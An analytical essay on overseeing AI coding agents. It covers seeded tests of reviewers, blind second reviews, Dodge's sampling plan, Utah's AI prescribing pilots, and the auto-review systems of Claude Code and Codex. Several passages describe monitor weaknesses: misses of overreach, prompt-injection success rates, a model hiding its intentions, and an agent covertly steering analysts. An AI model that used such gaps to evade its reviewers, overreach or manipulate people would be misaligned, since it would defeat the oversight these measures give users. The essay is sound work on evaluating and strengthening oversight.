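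If a company plants 50 fake dangerous commands among an agent's prompts and its reviewers reject 7, the estimated detection rate is 14%. With so few tests, the 95% range runs from about 7% to 26% (using Wilson's formula, which suits small counts). If the same reviewers have approved 300 actions in a row, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 4% if they catch 26% of harmful actions, but 14% if they catch 7%. With 500 tests and 70 rejections, the range for the detection rate would narrow to between 11% and 17%.

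Running many tests takes a lot of reviewing, mainly because the tests should be rare. At one fake in every 100 prompts, reviewers have to answer 50,000 prompts to see 500 fakes. Planting fakes more often gives a result sooner but probably overstates how well reviewers catch real dangerous commands. Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers who see a dangerous command every 20 prompts are likely to catch a larger share than they would if one appeared every few thousand. Reviewers who know about the tests may also read more carefully because they expect to be scored.

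How much this matters depends on how the company uses the estimate. If it keeps planting tests permanently, its reviewers will stay more alert, and the estimate will be about right for them. If it tests for a month and applies the result to last year's approvals, it will overestimate how many bad requests reviewers caught then, because they weren't being tested. A company could measure the effect by randomly assigning some reviewers to get a planted test in 1 of every 50 prompts and others in 1 of every 500. If both groups catch about the same share, frequent testing isn't distorting the result much.

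The fakes also have to resemble the harm the company is worried about. Seven rejections out of 50 could mean that reviewers caught 7 of 10 commands that wipe a folder and none of 40 that quietly send data elsewhere. The catch rates would then be 70% and 0%, and the overall 14% would be badly wrong for both kinds. Destructive commands are easy to fake, but overreach is much harder, because whether an email to the auditor is a problem depends on what the user said an hour earlier, and a convincing fake has to fit that conversation. Replaying real incidents in a similar project probably works best, although some reviewers may recognise them.

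### A blind second review

A company can use real actions instead of fake ones if it adds a second reviewer. This reviewer judges the same actions without seeing the first reviewer's answers, and the overlap between their findings shows how much each one misses.

Say that Ana flags 12 harmful actions in a month's log, Ben flags 20, and 4 appear on both lists. Ana found 4 of Ben's 20, so she seems to catch about one harmful action in five. If her 12 are a fifth of the total, the total is 60:

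total ≈ (Ana's flags × Ben's flags) / flags in common = (12 × 20) / 4 = 60

Ana and Ben found 28 different actions between them, so they both missed about 32 of the estimated 60. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging one catch and checking how many fish in the next catch have tags. A small change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. If Ana and Ben had found 3 actions in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be 80, and with 5 it would be 48.

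A more serious weakness is the assumption that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose there are really 100 harmful actions, and 40 of them are hidden inside scripts that neither Ana nor Ben opens. Their lists would be the same as before, so the estimate would still be 60, and Ana's detection rate would look like 20% when it was really 12%. The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same actions and too high when they have opposite strengths. The first error is more likely for two people with similar training who read the same prompts.

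Anthropic's experiment can be used to check the method, because Anthropic knew the true number of dangerous commands, which was 1,053. The testers rejected 143 of them, the automated reviewer blocked 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives a total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978, which is 7% too low. But a company would mostly want to know how many dangerous commands got past both, and the estimate implies 35 when the true number was 110.

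Someone also has to confirm that the flagged actions were harmful, since two reviewers' false alarms seldom coincide and would inflate the estimated total. The second review can happen the next day without holding up the agent, but it must include the actions the first reviewer rejected, or there will be no overlap to count. Reviewing a random tenth of the log saves time but leaves only about a tenth of the overlap. For Ana and Ben, that would usually be one action or none, too few for a useful estimate.

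### Looking for harm afterwards

In an *outcome audit*, an auditor picks actions at random and finds out what each one did, for example whether a push broke the build or exposed a password. If a thorough auditor finds no harm in 300 randomly chosen pushes, the harm rate among such pushes is probably below 1%, even if the reviewer approved them without reading them. At 15 minutes per push, the audit takes 75 hours. That is reasonable for an action the agent takes thousands of times a month, but hard to justify for one it takes twice.

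The audit covers only the actions that ran, so the auditor should also examine the rejections. The auditor must select cases at random, because complaints reveal only the harm that someone noticed and reported. The auditor also needs a log that the agent can't edit, preferably with a saved copy of whatever each action changed.

The method doesn't work for hidden harm, such as a data leak. If the harm is irreversible, the auditor may well find it, but too late. Counting destroyed archives would show a company its agent's harm rate, but the losses would far outweigh the value of the information. For actions like these, the company has to collect the evidence where mistakes do no damage, such as in an isolated copy of the system, and accept some doubt about whether the agent would do the same on the original.

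### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A company with good estimates still needs a rule for when to stop asking and when to start again. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published one for factories in 1943, in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row pass.
2. After that, inspect only a random fraction f of the items.
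3. When an inspected item turns out to be defective, return to inspecting everything.

(Here f is the sampling fraction, not the false rejection rate.) If a share p of the items is defective and the inspector never misses a defect, the share of items inspected in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The term (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance that i items in a row are good. When defects are very rare, this chance is close to 1 and F is close to f. When defects are common, long runs of good items almost never happen, so the factory inspects nearly everything. A defective item gets out only if nobody inspects it, so the share of all items that leave the factory defective is p × (1 − F).

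With i = 50, f = 0.1 and p = 2%, the chance of 50 good items in a row is about 36%. The factory inspects 23% of its items, and about 1.5% of the items it ships are defective.

If the inspector catches only a share d of the defects, they find a defect in a share p × d of the items they inspect. So 1 − p × d replaces 1 − p in the formula, and the share of items that go out defective becomes p × (1 − F × d). The following table compares a perfect inspector with one who catches 13.6% of defects, as Anthropic's testers did.

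| Defective items (p) | Perfect inspector: share inspected | Perfect inspector: pass out defective | d = 13.6%: share inspected | d = 13.6%: pass out defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 11% | 1.97% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 13% | 3.9% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | 31% | 19% |

With a perfect inspector, Dodge's plan keeps the defective share of outgoing items to at most about 2.2%, however bad production gets, because more defects trigger more inspection. This guarantee is the plan's main attraction, but it fails when the inspector misses most defects. At a defect rate of 20%, such an inspector still checks only a sample of items most of the time, and nearly all the defects get through.

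Rules that give an agent autonomy after a run of approvals closely resemble this plan, but some leave out the random checks. Claude Code, for example, never sends the user a sample of the commands that a saved allow rule permits, so a harmful command can't trigger a return to full review unless someone notices it another way.

Even with sampling, full review resumes late. If a perfect reviewer sees a tenth of the actions, an average of nine harmful ones run before the reviewer catches one. If the reviewer detects only 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, the average is about 73. Nobody can recall a few hundred emails the way a factory can often recall and inspect its last few hundred items. The formula also assumes that defects occur independently and at a steady rate, but an agent's mistakes may come in clusters.

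### Utah's staged approvals for AI prescribing

Utah is trying something similar with AI systems that prescribe drugs. The state can agree not to enforce certain licensing rules against a company for a year while the company tests a product. In three pilots, physicians first review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally review only a sample. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for common conditions, and Legion's renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's system, whose pilot started on October 5, 2026, writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

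| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, up to the 500th |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Result required to advance | "Consistent safety", with no figure | Over 98% agreement with physicians in the first stage and over 99% in the next | At least 95% agreement, no missed "hard stops", and state approval |

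Doctronic's terms are the vaguest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists benchmarks for each stage, including agreement between the AI and physicians, but sets no pass mark for any of them. All parties signed it, despite its title. The requirement of consistent safety comes from the Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The AI policy office has published exact figures for Legion. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the conditions for Nolla, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the patient numbers.

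A 95% requirement is less strict than it sounds because agreement with physicians is an approval rate, which rises when physicians miss errors. Suppose the AI makes a wrong decision in 10% of cases. If physicians notice every error, they will agree with it 90% of the time and it will fail, but if they notice only half of the errors, they will agree 95% of the time and it will pass. The American College of Physicians also argued in a letter to the medical board's chair that agreement rates alone don't show that Doctronic's system is safe to use independently.

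The sample for Nolla is also small. If physicians agree with exactly 95 of the first 100 decisions, the long-run rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* by KSL, a local broadcaster. Those cases could be much better evidence than the 100 patients if physicians judged them without seeing the AI's answer.

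Nolla's rule on hard stops is more useful because it concerns a specific dangerous mistake. A hard stop is a case that the AI must send to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. The rule requires zero misses, but 100 patients may include very few such cases. An AI that misses one in ten hard stops would still have a 59% chance of missing none out of five. A miss is also counted only if a physician notices it. Seeded tests would help with both problems, since the state could submit 50 invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

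#### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's results show why the choice of measure matters. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. A 91% agreement rate would have failed both Legion's and Nolla's requirements, although those pilots may not count a request for more information as disagreement. The requests are also mildly reassuring, because they show that the physicians were not approving everything.

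A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the second review could only raise this figure, because the second physician never saw the renewals that the first had approved. A blind second review of all the cases, or of a random sample, could also have found mistaken approvals. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

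For public reports, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* does ask companies for better evidence, a comparison of how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. If two physicians disagree about 9% of renewals, a 9% disagreement rate with the AI is unremarkable. The comparison is fair only if the physicians judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, which could anchor them. The companies should also publish the results that led to each change of stage, so that outsiders can check whether "consistent safety" had a definite meaning.

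Disagreements also differ in severity, and a single agreement rate would count a missing lab result the same as a dangerous drug combination. Doctronic scores the risk of each disagreement, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that none scored above "minor-to-moderate risk" in about the first three months.

A sample of 250 patients is small for a list of 191 drugs. If each patient renews one drug, that is little more than one patient per drug, and common drugs will account for most of the cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a much stronger test in January, with physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total. For the next stage, Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample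 10% of cases, while the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for 1,000 patients.

#### After the last stage

The final stage relies on small samples. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 renewals a month, 1% of them are wrong, and physicians review 5%. Even if they recognise every error they see, they have only about a 40% chance of finding any that month. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to 63%.

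Doctronic's agreement has no equivalent of Dodge's third step, so an error in the last stage doesn't automatically bring back full review. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, require a plan to fix a problem or, according to its letter to the board, modify the pilot. These are strong powers, but someone has to decide to use them, and cancelling a programme is a bigger decision than returning to an earlier stage for a month.

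The state also has to find out when something goes wrong. Doctronic must report any bad health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but it doesn't have to contact patients and ask. Nolla must report harmful events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and KSL reports that Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins. These measures are closer to an outcome audit, and skin irritation is easier to spot than a slow drug interaction. A physician chosen by the licensing board also provides some outside supervision of Nolla's reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows state-vetted auditors to receive Nolla's data for statistical validation.

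The system may also change after it passes. Physicians called 31% of the referrals from Doctronic's AI overly cautious, and the company's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. That might be good for patients, but the first 250 patients would then have tested a more cautious system than the one in use. TechTarget cites a similar warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it first received. The agreement describes regular updates to the AI but doesn't require Doctronic to repeat the first stage after an update.

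### A checklist for one class of action

Take a company that wants its agent to push code to side branches of one private repository without asking. These branches hold unfinished work, and a colleague can usually undo a bad push in a few minutes. Before dropping approval, the company should be able to do all of the following:

1. *Define the class by what the action does and where.* The rule should cover pushes to side branches of this repository while it is private, and exclude pushes that overwrite a colleague's work.
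2. *Describe the worst plausible result.* If it is both serious and irreversible, approval should stay, or the company should find a technical way to make the harm impossible.
3. *Choose a tolerable harm rate before looking at the data.* For side branches, 1% might be acceptable.
4. *Measure the reviewers with seeded tests, and use the low end of the range.* If they catch 40 of 50 fakes, the range is 67% to 89%, and the company needs about 450 clean approvals to support a limit of 1%. If they catch 7 of 50, it needs about 4,300 and would do better to audit outcomes.
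5. *Check the reviewers' blind spots.* Someone with different expertise should judge a sample that includes approvals and rejections, without seeing the earlier answers.
6. *Audit a random sample of outcomes,* after waiting long enough for typical problems to appear.
7. *Start with partial autonomy.* A person should still review a random tenth of the pushes, and every push should remain easy to undo.
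8. *Name someone who can withdraw the permission,* and set a date on which it expires unless that person renews it.

Approval should return automatically if any of these things happens:

- A reviewer, auditor or colleague confirms a harmful push. One is enough, as in Dodge's plan. The company should also go back through the unreviewed pushes, because there are probably others.
- The company changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can use. Evidence about the old version can help decide what to test, but the count of clean approvals starts again.
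- The setting changes, for example because someone makes the repository public or connects it to a system that publishes code automatically.
- The agent starts doing a different kind of work, such as long unattended tasks when the record came from short supervised ones.
- The random reviews or audits stop, or the people doing them begin to miss seeded tests. The agent may be as safe as before, but the company would no longer find out if it weren't.

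## Asking less often and checking better

Extra approval prompts can make an agent more dangerous if each one wears down the person who has to answer the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off for a coding agent. Software gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a reviewer whose detection rate depends on n, the number of requests so far:

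d = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review before they start missing dangerous actions. Each request beyond C lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, from 100% to a minimum of 20%. If C is 50, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 60th request and 20% from the 90th onward.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of which Turan labelled dangerous. At a capacity of 50, a smaller share of the dangerous actions gets through when the software sends 72% of all actions for review (22%) than when it sends every action (39%).

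Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it, so a different slope or floor would change the figures. An attacker could also exploit an overloaded reviewer.

The benefit also depends on which actions the software skips. Even at their lowest detection rate, Turan's reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, so skipping actions at random would let more harm through. Skipping helps only if the skipped actions are safer than average, because the dangerous ones then come up earlier, while the reviewer is still fresh.

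A much bigger problem with Turan's model is that it assumes a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so they started below the model's floor. Asking such reviewers less often can't achieve much by itself, and something else has to do most of the checking.

### Isolation comes first

A company can remove most prompts without judging any individual action by running the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It has to ask only when it needs to go beyond these limits.

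*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (93%) stayed inside the isolated environment and went ahead without a reviewer. Isolation doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it protects against the ten-thousandth action as well as the first.

Isolation protects only what is outside the boundary. An isolated command in Claude Code can still delete the agent's working folder, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Useful work often requires crossing the boundary, for example to install a package or push code. Setting up each exception takes effort, so some users make the exceptions far too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the isolated environment.

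OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the boundary first, for example by adding one scratch folder to the places where the agent may write. Claude Code can make narrower exceptions for network access. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the automated reviewer judges the list together with the command, and the software allows access to only those sites for that one command.

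### Approving a plan or a finished piece of work

A person can also review a whole plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's *plan mode*, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves it. Users can rewrite the plan or send it back with comments. When they approve it, they choose whether to check each edit or leave the rest to auto mode.

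One readable question can therefore replace dozens of unreadable ones, and users seem to engage with it, since they reject 39% of plans. But the user approves a description, and the agent can depart from it by mistake or because something unexpected happens. A plan to upload a report to an internal drive doesn't specify what the agent should do if the upload fails. Developers who rely on the plan to predict what the agent will do are likely to miss such departures, so something still has to check the actions.

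Plan mode also has two weaknesses. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but it approves the plan if the approval prompt is open. In terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, the software doesn't block edits during planning, and the agent is only instructed not to make them.

*Checkpoints* put the person's review at chosen points in the task. A user in auto mode can add an ask rule for `git push`, so the agent edits and tests freely but stops before it uploads anything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a version called batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. The reviewer can then see the combined effect of several steps, which is often hard to see from separate prompts. Batch review works well for edits the user can undo, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

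Users can also set a checkpoint in ordinary language, such as "wait until I review before deploying". Claude Code's automated reviewer then blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction may be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

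The team that develops Claude Code uses checkpoints for its own finished changes. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises a post that Anthropic published on October 15, 2026. Every change first goes through automated tests, code review and a security review. A model then sorts the changes by risk:

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use | None |
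| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the system that installs updates | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second model can still call for a person when the first has rated a change as low risk.

Between June and September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%. Reversals are better evidence than approvals because they depend on what the code did. The team also tracks incidents, because if reversals and incidents rise, people are spending the time they saved on review making repairs. Still, the lower share of reversals doesn't show that reducing human approvals was safe. The team also improved its automated checks, and if many of the additional changes were small, the share needing reversal would have fallen anyway.

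In November, Anthropic released a similar system for other companies. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that each team writes a policy listing which changes an agent may approve and which need a person. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode before requiring the agent's approval. A team could use this period to compare the agent's decisions with its reviewers' decisions, but it should investigate disagreements rather than assume the reviewers were right.

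### How auto mode decides

Auto mode checks actions one at a time, as a human reviewer would, but uses the slowest and most expensive check on only a few of them:

1. *Rules* settle the simple cases. File searches and most edits inside the project folder run immediately, as do actions that match a narrow allow rule.
2. A *fast filter* looks at nearly everything else. It is a language model that answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
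3. A *slower check* re-examines whatever the filter flags. The model gets the same information but reasons about it before deciding.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. One drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

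Anthropic's tests from March 2026 show what the slower check adds and what it costs:

| | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this because blocking one in 12 harmless actions would constantly disrupt the agent's work.

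The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's history. In other cases the reviewer treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one, which is a small version of the argument from repeated approvals. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

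Anthropic's current documentation describes a strict reading of consent. Saying "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block, because the user has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user says it is a standing permission. The documentation doesn't give a miss rate for this stricter reading.

Some evidence suggests that the reviewer has become better at catching deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the reviewer. The overall miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

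### Auto mode against manual approval in real sessions

The experiment with 1,053 testers strongly favoured auto mode, but its setting was artificial. The best evidence from real work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious, unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

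Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a randomised comparison, and the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 20 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 20 in both cases. If they flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes were equally safe.

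Other differences could have made auto mode look worse than it is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each has more opportunities for harm. A company could get a much clearer answer by randomly assigning willing teams to one mode or the other for a month and auditing a random sample of their work.

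On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. These results all come from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that answers email, where the reviewer has to judge what one person would want another to know.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, approves or denies requests to leave Codex's isolated environment. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the boundary stays the same and a second agent answers the requests in place of the user. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, this second agent can also see the first agent's messages and the results of its commands.

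In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 requests reached Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review missed 9.7% of invented overreaching actions. That is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic tested real cases, which may be less obvious than invented ones. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users at OpenAI had approved. This is good evidence that it rarely blocks what users would allow, but weak evidence of its accuracy, since people approve many things they shouldn't and some of its denials in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct.

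Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, compared the two products in July 2026, using 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that difference came from the models. Without any reviewer, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.09% of the time, on average, against the latest Claude models. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%, but Anthropic's reviewer had almost none left to stop, so the test is weak evidence of which reviewer is better. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

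Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also point out that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the isolated environment, where Auto-review does not check actions.

### Making people better reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to put far more effort into their reviewers. They also support batch review, automatic checks and clear limits on what an agent may do without approval, so they aren't defending a prompt for every action. But they think oversight will fail unless companies protect the attention and skill it requires, and they propose several ways to do this.

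*Deliberate friction* makes reviewers think before answering. The software might prompt them to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their mind. It might also offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

*Rotation* moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues combine it with compulsory breaks and shifts for long or high-stakes work. Regular *practice without AI* is meant to preserve the knowledge reviewers need to recognise a mistake.

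*Separate reviewers* don't benefit from the action they approve. A developer who wants to finish a task has a reason to click "yes" that a colleague with no stake in the task doesn't have. The employer must also avoid rewarding the colleague for the number of requests they clear.

Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers don't rely on tired people to notice that they are tired. Seeded tests can support these measures, since a reviewer who misses one can take a break or get more training. But Mitchell and colleagues listed ideas mostly from research on other kinds of automation, and did not test whether combining them improves detection when people review an agent's actions.

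A recent experiment by Anthropic casts some doubt on the idea of having reviewers decide first. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an invented programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. Analysts who had already expressed a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

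The agent's arguments could evidently still persuade them after they had formed an opinion. But both options were reasonable, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, and people might be harder to talk out of the view that a command will delete customers' files. Reviewers might also be less likely to abandon a written decision that they have to justify changing than a preference they mentioned in conversation.

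### What each approach costs

The main objection to automated review is Bainbridge's irony of automation. Auto mode returns to human approval after repeated blocks, which is when the agent is most likely to be doing something unusual. The user, who may not have looked at the session for hours, must then work out what the agent was trying to do and whether the reviewer was right to block it. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia describes a similar risk in the workplace. After months of reliable performance, employees learn that their checks rarely change anything, but their employer still expects them to step in when the system fails.

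Automated review should also help people detect harm, because harmful actions are more common among the actions it blocks. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the error rates from March, the reviewer would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless actions. About one in six blocked actions would then be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A person who checked only the blocked actions would be much less exposed to the low-prevalence effect, but would not see the two harmful actions that got through.

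The main drawback of friction is the time it takes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw full details and a log took a median of 39 seconds per decision. At that speed, someone would need almost eight hours to answer the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, without breaks or extra questions. Inc. Russia reports that in a study of Anthropic's own staff, agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working day to read everything their agents produced.

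Friction can also become routine. A reviewer who has to answer "What assumption does this approval rest on?" may think carefully at first but be pasting in the same sentence by the fiftieth request. Changing the question could slow this down, as changing the appearance of warnings did in the experiments on habituation, but it probably wouldn't prevent it. Friction is therefore most likely to work if it applies to only a few requests a day, which requires isolation or an automated reviewer to handle the rest.

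Practice without AI doesn't have this problem, because it takes place away from the prompts, but it uses some of the time the agent saves. Losing that time is reasonable for the people a company relies on in an emergency, but harder to justify for everyone who uses an agent.

### What should still go to a person

Under both approaches, a person still reviews an action when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Mitchell and colleagues want explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential action, and suggest a second human reviewer for some of these actions. Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode for this kind of work and checks each action by hand.

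Messages to other people are another common exception. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A mistake in one of these messages also causes problems for someone else, and the sender can't reliably take the message back.

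Auto mode also asks the user to approve some deletions. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder or the entire disk with a command that Claude Code recognises, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the software refuses the deletion, and after three unanswered prompts it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking. Failing to answer therefore never counts as approval, but a user who is present can still click "yes" without reading the prompt.

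The two approaches differ more over who should answer the prompts. In Claude Code and Codex, this is usually the user, who is waiting for the task to finish. Mitchell and colleagues would prefer someone who gains nothing from approving. That would be impractical for hundreds of prompts a day, but a company could manage it for three. Anthropic's team already requires two people to approve its riskiest code.
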